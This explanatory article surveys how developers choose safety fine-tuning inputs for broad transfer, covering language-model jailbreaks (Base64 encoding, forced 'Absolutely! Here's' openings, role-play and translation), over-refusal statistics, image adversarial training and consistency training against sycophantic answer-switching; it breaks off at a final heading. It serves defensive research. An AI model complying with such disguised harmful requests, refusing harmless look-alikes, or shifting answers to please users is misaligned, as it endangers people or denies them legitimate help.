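# Choosing which inputs to train safety behaviour on for the broadest transfer

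## What it means to choose training inputs for safety

Safety training is the stage of building an AI model in which developers teach it to avoid harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to commit a crime. For a language model, this stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection of writing. Developers then give the model examples of how it should respond. These examples can cover only a tiny share of the inputs that users will later send, so developers have to choose which ones to include and rely on transfer, meaning safe behaviour on kinds of input that the training set did not contain. They can train on the one input that triggers the bad behaviour most strongly, train on a broad sample, or search for the model's failures and train on those.

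Safety behaviour needs to transfer because pretraining data is larger and more diverse than safety data, so a model picks up many abilities that safety training never covers. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called the resulting failure mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken* (2023). They asked Anthropic's Claude v1.3 what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, and it refused. When they asked the same question in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, the model understood it and recommended a reciprocating saw instead of refusing.

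Wei and colleagues also described jailbreaks (prompts that get a safety-trained model to do what its training forbids) that rely instead on competing objectives. Such a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance by demanding that the answer begin with "Absolutely! Here's". Training on a wider range of inputs is a more obvious remedy for the Base64 failure than for this one.

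The gap has persisted in models released since 2023. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three chat models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and German, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. To test whether the models were failing to recognize harmful requests in the low-resource languages, the researchers took the models' activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it reads) on prompts in the well-resourced languages. They subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gave a direction along which harmful prompts score higher. The same direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, well above chance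 in every case, although the harmful prompts scored lower than they did in English. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored many of the missing refusals, but not all. So in many cases a model's activations encode that a request is harmful, and the model answers it anyway.

### How refusal training works

The usual tool is fine-tuning, which means further training of an already pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to lower the loss

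L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th word or word fragment of the response. The loss is small when the model gives the desired response a high probability. In refusal training the prompts include harmful requests, and the responses to those decline. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, give the stock example: "How to build the bomb?" paired with "I'm sorry...".

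That loss has no term for prompts outside the training set, so whatever the model does with them is a by-product. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 illegal requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, then tested it on held-out inputs, which are kept out of training to test transfer. The model did well on plain illegal requests but badly on four unfamiliar attack families, which are groups of attacks that share a technique, such as putting the request in the past tense. Yet when the researchers sampled up to 128 answers to each attack and kept the best, the attacks succeeded 60% less often on average. This is a generous test, since one refusal in 128 is of little use, but it suggests that the model could refuse these attacks and that training had not made refusal the default.

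### Three ways to fill a training set

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop writing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. Before this training, the model refuses most plain requests. It complies with 70% of requests for the message as film dialogue, 30% of those in Yoruba, and a few per cent of most others. (The numbers are invented.) Each of these framings is a trigger, a feature of the input that makes the model show the unwanted behaviour. The three choices would produce quite different training sets of 1,000 prompts.

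| Choice | What goes into the training set |
| --- | --- |
| Strongest-trigger training | 1,000 requests for phishing messages, all in the form of a film scene |
| Coverage training | 50 requests in each of twenty framings and languages, film scenes among them, whether or not the model fails on them |
| Mined training | 1,000 requests on which the model failed, out of a pool of 50,000: mostly film scenes, a good number in Yoruba, few plain ones |

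Each choice rests on an assumption about how the model generalises. Training on the strongest trigger, the film scene, works well if the weaker triggers exploit the same weakness, because fixing it then fixes them all. If they do not, the model may learn only to refuse film scenes. Coverage includes many prompts that the model already handles, in the hope that variety will teach it to recognise what all the harmful requests have in common. Mined training includes fewer of these prompts, but its results depend on how the developer searches for failures. Sampling finds only failures that are in the pool. Optimization, in which an algorithm alters the wording step by step until the model complies, can find strings that a person would probably never write.

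Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, provide a large example of coverage. They took 2,500 harmful English prompts, cut out the words that made each one harmful, translated the remaining template and filled the gaps again to produce training material in 44 languages. The models they fine-tuned on this material became safer in those languages and, by a similar amount, in languages absent from it. Developers want this kind of transfer, but the experiment did not compare coverage with a mined or single-trigger set of the same size.

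Developers face the same choice outside language models. In concept erasure, for instance, they change an image generator so that it no longer produces nudity or a certain artist's style. They can train on the concept's name, on paraphrases or on optimized prompts.

### Strongest against which model?

Which trigger is strongest depends on the model, and training changes the model. After a few hundred film-scene examples, the phishing model may refuse nearly all film scenes, leaving the request in Yoruba, at 30%, as the most effective input. In strongest-trigger training, the developer measures once, on the untreated model, and keeps training on the film scene. A developer who measures again and switches to whatever now works is doing mined training in rounds.

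Searching for attacks on a fixed model also tends to produce less varied attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both attacker and defender, with each role improving against the other. For comparison, they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. That attacker settled into a few patterns, such as requests for a disinformation campaign, whatever topic it started from. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning.

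The distinction also matters for testing. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) taught models to treat a jailbreak as they would treat the bare request inside it. In one version, the model imitated a fixed set of responses generated in advance. In the other, it wrote new responses throughout training, and a frozen copy of the original model, which saw only the bare request, scored them. On the small model Qwen3-4B, both versions reduced the success rate of a fixed set of held-out jailbreaks from 32% to zero. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defended model. It succeeded on roughly 12% of held-out harmful requests against the version trained on fixed responses, a weakness the fixed test had missed completely, and on none against the other. The gap was smaller on Qwen3-8B and roughly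 zero on gpt-oss-20b, so a fixed test does not always overstate a defence's strength.

### Inputs, order and responses

Developers choose the training inputs, their order, and the response paired with each one. Studies often change two or three of these at once.

Changing only the responses can have a large effect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B several times on the same 256 safety prompts, varying only the replies. When the replies opened with a stock refusal and then explained it, the model answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When the replies contained only the explanation, it answered 71%. The model complied with 2% of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark with or without the refusal sentence, but removing the sentence raised compliance on a second harmful set from 2% to 6%. Moving the refusal sentence to the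 end of the reply, rather than removing it, raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%.

The order of training examples has a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. They kept the pairs and the number of training steps the same, and compared shuffled examples with examples ordered from easy to hard. Ordering them cut Llama-3-8B's harmful responses from 28.9% to 23.4% on one benchmark and from 15.6% to 8.5% on another. Qwen3-8B improved by two to five points, which is within the spread between its training runs.

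Effects of this size could easily pass for the benefit of better inputs. Suppose one team trains on mined prompts with careful explanations, another trains on a broad sample with one-line refusals, and the first team's model turns out safer. Nobody can say whether the mining did it. A fair comparison therefore changes only which inputs go in. It keeps the starting model, the number of examples and the training steps the same, along with the rule for ordering the examples and the way of producing responses. (The responses themselves cannot always be identical, since different prompts need different answers.)

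Few studies manage all of this. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) compare training on the hardest half of a prompt pool with training on a random half, and they give each prompt the same response in both conditions. However, one model saw its prompts from hardest to easiest, while the other saw them in random order. They attribute the difference in results to selection alone, but order may account for some of it.

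### Two costs: attacks that succeed and harmless requests refused

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of attack inputs on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour. A judge, often another language model, decides which responses count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, which requires similar harmful goals, the same standard of success and the same rule for combining repeated attempts. The rule about attempts matters because an attack that works 5% of the time on a single try will work at least once in twenty independent tries 64% of the time, so both figures can describe the same attack on the same model.

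A compliance rate is also specific to the set of attacks used to measure it. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English but with 13.7% of them in translation.

A more basic defect is that a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests. Model A gives in to 8 of the attacks and refuses 5 of the harmless requests, so its attack success rate is 8% and its over-refusal (the share of harmless requests it refuses) is 5%. Model B answers all 200 with "I can't help with that", so its attack success rate is 0% and its over-refusal is 100%. Model B is useless, but it scores as safer than Model A when only the attacks are counted.

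A test of over-refusal is informative only if its harmless requests are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Almost any model will answer a question about the weather, so testers use benign look-alikes, which are harmless inputs that look like attacks. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call them pseudo-malicious prompts and give "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" as an example. Kim and Kim use a question about how to blow up a balloon. Neuwinger and colleagues create matched pairs by filling the same template once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones.

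On those pairs, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave in to fewer than 1% of the attacks but refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless twins. Qwen3.5-27B resisted attacks about as well but refused only 3.5% of the harmless twins on one of the two test sets. Safety training can push a model to refuse too much. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B on their own corpus, the attack success rate fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. A further round of preference training lowered over-refusal only to 19.8%. The over-refusal figures are probably too high, because human raters agreed with just 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

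The common remedy is to put harmless look-alikes in the training set as well as the test set. Liu and colleagues have their attacker disguise both harmful and harmless requests, and the defender loses points for refusing the harmless ones, so refusing everything is no longer a winning strategy. A fair comparison also requires that both training sets include look-alikes. If only one does, a difference in over-refusal may have nothing to do with how the developers chose the harmful prompts.

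## Image classifiers trained on one attack, the average attack or the worst attack

Researchers who defend image classifiers have compared these choices since at least 2019. Their experiments are cleaner than those on language models because each image has a fixed correct label, so scoring an answer doesn't require a judge, and each attack is a change to the image with a stated maximum size.

### Adversarial training against one attack

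An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In adversarial training, the developer makes such images on purpose. For each training image, an algorithm searches for an alteration that raises the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the altered image with the correct label. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the goal as

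min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label, δ for the alteration and Δ for the set of alterations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, takes a small step that raises it, moves the image back inside Δ if the step went too far, and repeats. The weights then change a little, and the next search runs against the new weights. So adversarial training is already a kind of mined training, though the search covers only one attack family.

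Δ is usually a ball around the image. An ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a limit ε. An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 ball lies between the two. Other attacks rotate, warp or recolour the image, which changes many pixels by large amounts but leaves the object easy to recognise.

### Training on every attack or on the worst one

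Training a classifier against one type of attack can leave it vulnerable to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a classifier on ℓ∞ noise using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The classifier labelled 71.0% of test images correctly under that noise, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between the noise and a small rotation or shift.

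They proposed two objectives for training on n attacks at once. Write Aₖ(xᵢ) for the image that attack k produces from xᵢ:

AVG: min_θ Σᵢ (1/n) Σₖ ℓ(f_θ(Aₖ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

MAX: min_θ Σᵢ maxₖ ℓ(f_θ(Aₖ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Suppose a developer has three attacks and three training images, with these invented losses:

| Image | Noise | Rotation | Recolouring | AVG trains on | MAX trains on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
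| Cat | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | all three (mean 1.2) | noise |
| Truck | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | all three (mean 1.0) | rotation |
| Ship | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | all three (mean 1.2) | noise |

Noise has the highest average loss, 1.5, so strongest-trigger training would use noise on all three images. AVG is coverage training across attack families. MAX is mined training, since it uses whichever attack gives the current classifier the highest loss on each image. Under MAX the classifier never trains on a recoloured image, because recolouring is never the worst attack on any one image, even though its average loss (1.0) is higher than rotation's (0.9).

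Tramèr and Boneh tested both objectives on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy when the attacker picks the worse of two attacks for each image. The last column is the accuracy a classifier could reach if it did as well on each attack as a classifier trained on that attack alone.

| Dataset and attacks | Better of the two specialists | AVG | MAX | Best achievable |
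| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |

Training on the average attack and training on the worst attack both beat training on a single attack, by a huge margin where the attacks differ most, and both fall five to nine points short of the best achievable result. The choice between them makes little difference here. These tests used the same attack families as the training, so they measure how well a classifier learns several defences at once rather than how well it transfers to new families.

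The MAX classifier was also less accurate against mixtures of attacks than against each attack separately. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the budget between a smaller rotation and fainter noise. Against this combination, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

A classifier trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 noise together on MNIST learned to ignore any pixel fainter than a threshold. This works against ℓ∞ noise because most of an MNIST image is black. It also made the loss flat around each image, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training had no gradient to follow and seemed to fail. Attacks that do not use gradients easily got past the threshold, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Researchers call this gradient masking. It is a risk whenever developers train on failures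 found by a search, because when the search stops finding failures, they cannot tell from that alone whether the failures are gone.

Maini and colleagues found AVG and MAX unreliable for a related reason. Against all three kinds of noise, MAX was more accurate than AVG on MNIST (42.1% to 34.9%) but less accurate on CIFAR-10 (34.9% to 40.6%). Their own method, which reached 58.4% on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compares the attack types at every step of building an alteration, rather than finishing one alteration per type and comparing the results. So part of the shortfall that Tramèr and Boneh measured probably comes from weak searches for alterations, and better searches can reduce it.

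### Why resisting one attack can weaken resistance to another

Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some is unavoidable in an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y most of the time, say 95%. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. If d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η = 0.02. A single weak feature then predicts the class barely better than chance, but the sum of all the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

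1. An ℓ∞ attacker may shift every feature by 2η, or 0.04. That hardly touches the strong feature, but it moves the mean of the weak sum from 200 to −200. A classifier that resists this attack has to rely on the strong feature.
2. An ℓ1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. That is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, while the same budget moves the weak sum by only 2. A classifier that resists this attack has to rely on the weak features.
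3. Now compare an input of class +1 under the ℓ∞ attack with an input of class −1 under the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1, with exactly the same probabilities. No classifier can tell the two apart, so whatever it answers is wrong for one of them.

The error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, no better than giving every input the same label. A similar proof covers ℓ∞ noise and rotation, where the attacker hides the strong feature among N positions. The minimum error is then 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

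Photographs have more than two kinds of feature, and the actual losses are much smaller than the theorem predicts. Some pairs of attacks do not conflict. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained classifiers on three datasets with increasingly strong pixel noise. As the noise got stronger, accuracy under rotation tended to fall, but accuracy under small local warps rose.

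Robustness to noise conflicts with robustness to recolouring. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) explain this using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A longer gradient makes small noise more harmful, and a larger component along the colour directions makes small colour shifts more harmful. But the classifier must still respond to whatever separates the classes. Suppose the image has two dimensions, the first of which is colour, the classes are separated along u = (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient g must satisfy g · u ≥ 1. The shortest such gradient is (0.8, 0.6), with length 1. If the classifier must also ignore colour, the shortest is (0, 1.67), which makes it two-thirds more sensitive to noise.

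On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, Xie and colleagues found a trade-off between attacks in existing methods for training on several of them. One method reached 25.5% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise, as good as a model trained on that attack alone, but only 2.9% under recolouring. Another reached 30.3% under recolouring but 4.7% under noise. Their own method predicts the type of attack from the image's spatial frequencies and uses different filters for each type. It reached 37.4% under recolouring and 13.6% under noise, which is a better balance, but its accuracy under noise is only about half that of the model trained on noise alone.

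### How MAX can turn into training on one attack

MAX covers several attacks only when different attacks are worst on different images. Suppose the developer in the example above raises the limit on noise, and the truck's noise loss goes from 0.5 to 2.0. Noise is now the worst attack on every image, so each update is the same as in training on noise alone.

Sun and colleagues observed this collapse. They trained classifiers with MAX on noise, warps and rotation, raised the strength of the noise step by step, and compared each classifier with one trained on noise only. The differences in accuracy under all three attacks shrank towards zero. Training does not necessarily correct the imbalance either. If the noise is strong enough that no classifier can resist it, its loss stays high after the classifier has learned all it can, and MAX keeps selecting it. (Regret, which compares the loss with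 the best achievable one, is meant to avoid this trap.)

AVG is less prone to the problem because every attack stays in the training set, but it can still be affected. When Sun and colleagues strengthened the noise used in AVG training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under noise rose from 49.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy under rotation fell from 65.0% to 51.4%. They also proved that, under standard technical conditions, the solution to MAX's optimization problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the attacks' losses. The two objectives therefore differ mainly in the weight they give each attack, and a developer using either one has to balance the attacks' strengths first.

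### Attacks that were not in training

A developer cannot put an attack that nobody has invented into either objective. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when training on a source attack S protects against a broader target attack T that includes everything S can do. They describe an attack by a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs that the attacker can make from x. Their key quantity is variation, the furthest apart that two inputs in the same neighbourhood can be in the classifier's features h:

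V(h, N) = E[ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ over x₁, x₂ in N(x) ].

If L_S and L_T are the expected losses under the two attacks, then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσ · V(h, T),

where ρ and σ limit how fast the loss and the classifier's final layer can change. The reasoning is short. The worst input in S and the worst input in T both lie in T's neighbourhood, so their features differ by at most the variation over T, and their losses can differ only in proportion.

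The developer cannot measure variation over an unknown T, so Dai and colleagues assume that variation over S limits it. Under this assumption, features that barely move under S cannot move much under T. They call the function that sets the limit an expansion function. They proved that one exists for linear features and noise balls of different shapes and sizes, but did not prove this for neural networks in general. Variation regularization relies on the assumption and adds λ · V(h, S) to the adversarial training loss. This term penalises a classifier whose features move a lot under the known attack, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

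A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ2 noise was tested on stronger noise, warps and recolouring. With the penalty, its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4% under warping and from 0.3% to 11.8% under the worst of all the attacks, but fell from 88.5% to 85.2% on unaltered images. For a classifier trained on ℓ∞ noise, worst-case accuracy rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten points. The training attack was the same with and without the penalty, so the gain came entirely from what the classifier learned from it. According to the paper, the bound can be loose and may predict actual losses poorly.

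A classifier can do well on average across new attacks and still fail badly on some of them. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers on 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). They scored each classifier as a percentage of the accuracy that a specialist reached on the same attack. The best average score was 67.8, but no classifier scored above 3.3 on its worst attack, where all of them did worse than random guessing. Other factors, such as extra data, can also hide the effect of the training attacks on the average ranking. The top classifier had trained on three kinds of noise with extra data. A classifier trained only on ℓ2 noise, with a million extra synthetic images, came second with 65.4, ahead of a three-noise classifier without extra data at 63.5.

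### Work since 2025

More recent experiments clarify the choice between AVG and MAX. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise, warping and recolouring. They also tried picking one attack at random for each batch of images.

| Training on all four attacks | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack | Hours of training |
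| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAX | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| AVG | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| One random attack per batch | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |

MAX improves the worst case by seven points and leaves the average unchanged. AVG has no advantage over random sampling, which takes a quarter of the time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, also found no advantage for AVG when they used 21 attacks. On CIFAR-10, AVG and random sampling both reached a weighted average accuracy of about 51.4%, but AVG took about 20 times as long. A third method, which samples an attack more often when the classifier does badly on it, reached 51.5%. The classifier had started at 33.5%, so covering many attack types mattered much more for average accuracy than the rule for choosing among them.

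Wang and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of attacks by briefly fine-tuning the starting classifier on one attack at a time. Training on noise improved accuracy under most of the other attacks, such as artificial fog or blur, but training on most of those reduced accuracy under noise. Summed over all the pairs, the effect on accuracy was slightly negative. Adding more attack types to a mixed training set steadily raised overall accuracy, though accuracy under noise fell slightly.

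However, a broader training set does not guarantee transfer to a held-out attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues began with a classifier trained on ℓ2 noise, which had 28.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise and 44.9% under recolouring, neither of which it had seen. After they fine-tuned it with MAX on ℓ2 noise and warping, accuracy under recolouring rose to 49.0%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell to 12.5%. Fine-tuning on only the newest attack, without replaying the old ones, was worse still. It largely undid the robustness gained against earlier attacks, and after three rounds, worst-case accuracy over the four attacks was 2.5%.

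The paper's most surprising result comes from a penalty similar to variation regularization. The penalty limits how far an attack can move the classifier's outputs from its outputs for the unaltered image, and the bound behind it no longer requires the new attack to include the old one. A classifier trained only on ℓ2 noise with this penalty reached 54.4% average accuracy over the four attacks and 31.3% in the worst case. This matched AVG training on all four attacks and took a third of the time. However, the result comes from one dataset and a favourable choice of first attack. In a broader test with twelve attack types and a weaker penalty, worst-case accuracy was only 5.9%. Still, changing what the model learns about one attack can sometimes produce as much transfer as training on three more.

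None of this has solved the problem. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from larger models, new objectives and training on several attacks as limited.

### From pixels to prompts

These experiments all used images, so applying them to language models takes some care. AVG and MAX are easy to adapt, since they need only a list of attacks and a loss for each. A developer could write three versions of a harmful request, one as a film scene, one in Yoruba and one in the past tense, then train on all three or only on the one the model handles worst. The risk of collapse remains, because if one jailbreak keeps the highest loss whatever the model learns, MAX will train only on that jailbreak. Random sampling is an alternative to AVG that takes less compute, and it is worth trying first.

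The definition of a neighbourhood also fits text, because N(x) can be any set of inputs, including all the rewordings of a request. A penalty on variation would then push the model to represent a request and its disguised versions alike. Han and colleagues pursue a similar aim with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the bare request.

The ball used for image classifiers does not carry over to prompts. In images, it guarantees that the right answer stays the same, since faint noise cannot turn a cat into a truck. With prompts, a small rewording can turn a request for a bomb into one for a bomb-shaped cake, so someone has to check that each altered prompt still deserves a refusal. The ball also gives the search a continuous space, whereas words change in jumps. Finally, it gives attacks of the same type a common scale of strength. There is no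 such scale on which a role-play prompt is twice as large as a translation, so balancing the attacks before using AVG or MAX takes trial and error.

The proofs also depend on the ball, meaning the set of perturbations within a fixed size limit. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem concerns particular noise limits, and Dai and colleagues' expansion functions relate one ball to another. Neither result implies that resistance to role-play prompts must weaken resistance to Base64-encoded prompts, or that it will transfer to them.

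The trade-off probably also takes a different form in language models. An image classifier that gives every image the same label is wrong about most of them, so when resisting different attacks requires different features, gaining accuracy against one attack can directly reduce accuracy against another. A language model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything, so any conflict between defences against different jailbreaks is more likely to appear as over-refusal.

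## Training on one biasing cue and testing on eight others

When a test has a fixed correct answer, a single sentence can serve as the attack. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, a model will often switch to B, which is a form of sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). It may then write several steps of reasoning in favour of B without mentioning the user's remark. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to resist this one cue and tested it on eight others. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but other researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment on newer models.

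### How the training works

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps.

1. Ask the model a question without any cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

The method needs no answer key, because the training target is whatever the model said without the biasing cue. The cue points to a random option, so it is sometimes correct. Chua and colleagues aimed to train the model to treat the cue as uninformative, and a cue that was always wrong could have taught it to avoid whatever the user suggested.

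They trained on 10,000 of these pairs, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. They then tested the model on questions from datasets not used in training. As a self-training control, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3.5 on its own answers to questions without cues, because any further fine-tuning might change how a model reacts to cues.

Their measure is the biased reasoning rate (BRR). For a wrong option w,

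BRR = P(model picks w | question with a cue for w) − P(model picks w | clean question).

GPT-3.5 picked the wrong option 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it and 12.5% of the time when nobody did, so its BRR was 23 points. After BCT the first figure was 15.6%, which leaves a BRR of about 3. The BRR ratio divides the rate after training by the rate before, giving 0.14 here, or an 86% reduction. (For two of the cues, "Are you sure?" and answer order, the researchers simply counted how often the model changed its answer.)

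### What transferred

| Cue | What the model sees | BRR before | After self-training | After BCT | BCT ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user favours an option | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Wrong example | The same question earlier in the prompt, with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
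| Black squares | A square marks the right option in the examples and a wrong one in the test question | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Distractor fact | Trivia about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Hindsight | Examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then one in which luck went the other way | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Planted answer | A wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
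| Copied argument | Someone's reasoning for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Answer order | Two texts to compare, in either order | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The held-out cues lost 37% of their effect on average. Self-training alone produced a 12% reduction, so about two-thirds of the transfer came from training on the cue. This proportion varies a lot between cues, and for black squares, self-training alone accounted for 18 of the 31 points lost.

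The trained cue had the second-weakest effect on the untreated model, after the distractor fact. The experiment therefore shows that training on a weak cue can reduce the effect of several stronger ones, but it doesn't test training on the strongest cue.

Similarity to the trained cue is a poor predictor of which cues improved. The planted answer kept 74% of its effect even though it puts a particular option forward, as a suggested answer does, while black squares, which look nothing like a suggestion, kept 41%. Ratios also make strong cues look more resistant to training than they are. The copied argument, the planted answer and the distractor fact each lost about eight points, but their ratios are 0.89, 0.74 and 0.42 because they started from different levels.

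### One wording or many

Chua and colleagues varied the cue they trained on. They had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, added a negated form ("I don't think the answer is..."), and put the cue in different places in the prompt. The average ratio on held-out cues was 0.63 with these variations and 0.80 with only one version. The self-training control, which used no cue, reached 0.88, so training on one version lowered the ratio by 0.08 more than self-training did, and training on the varied versions lowered it by 0.25 more.

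Most of the transfer therefore depended on variety within one cue. This is probably because a model can satisfy the training on one sentence by learning to ignore that sentence, whereas dozens of versions make it easier to learn something general about suggestions. The number of examples seems to matter less. A run with 2,000 cue examples instead of 10,000, mixed with far more ordinary instructions, still reached 0.66. Chua and colleagues report only the two extremes of variety, so a developer cannot tell from their result how many paraphrases are enough, or whether the transfer came from varying the wording, the negation or the position.

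In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) later separated the effects of a cue's wording and its position. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on suggested answers in 51 wordings, always at the start of the prompt. The models resisted new wordings about as well as familiar ones, provided the cue came before the answer options. The training transferred less well to new positions. In Llama, the share of the cue's effect that BCT removed was 87 percentage points lower when the cue came just after the options than when it came at the start of the prompt. When the cue came at the very end, the trained model followed it more often than the original model had.

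Training with cues in four positions made BCT work in both models when the cue was at the end of the prompt. In Llama, however, it halved the benefit when the cue was at the start, the position that earlier training had covered. The number of examples was fixed, so some of the improvement from covering more positions came at the expense of the original one.

### Why answer order and copied arguments barely changed

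BCT teaches a model to respond as if a piece of text were absent, but answer order involves no such text to ignore. Two options always come in some order, so there is no clean version of the question to take a target from. Chua and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the ratio of 0.95, which the self-training control matched.

The same limit showed up when they reworded the questions. Learning to ignore users' suggestions did not make the model's answers more consistent across ten paraphrases of each question. They measured consistency by the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model always picks the same option. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after training with either BCT or the control.

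For copied arguments, they hypothesize that the cue works differently. Most of the other cues plausibly anchor the model on an option, and it then finds reasons for that option. An argument supplies the reasons itself, so a model that has learned to disregard "I think it's B" can still pick up a false premise from the argument, reason from it and reach B on its own. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both are reasons to check, before training on one trigger, whether the others work the same way.

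### Does the transfer replicate?

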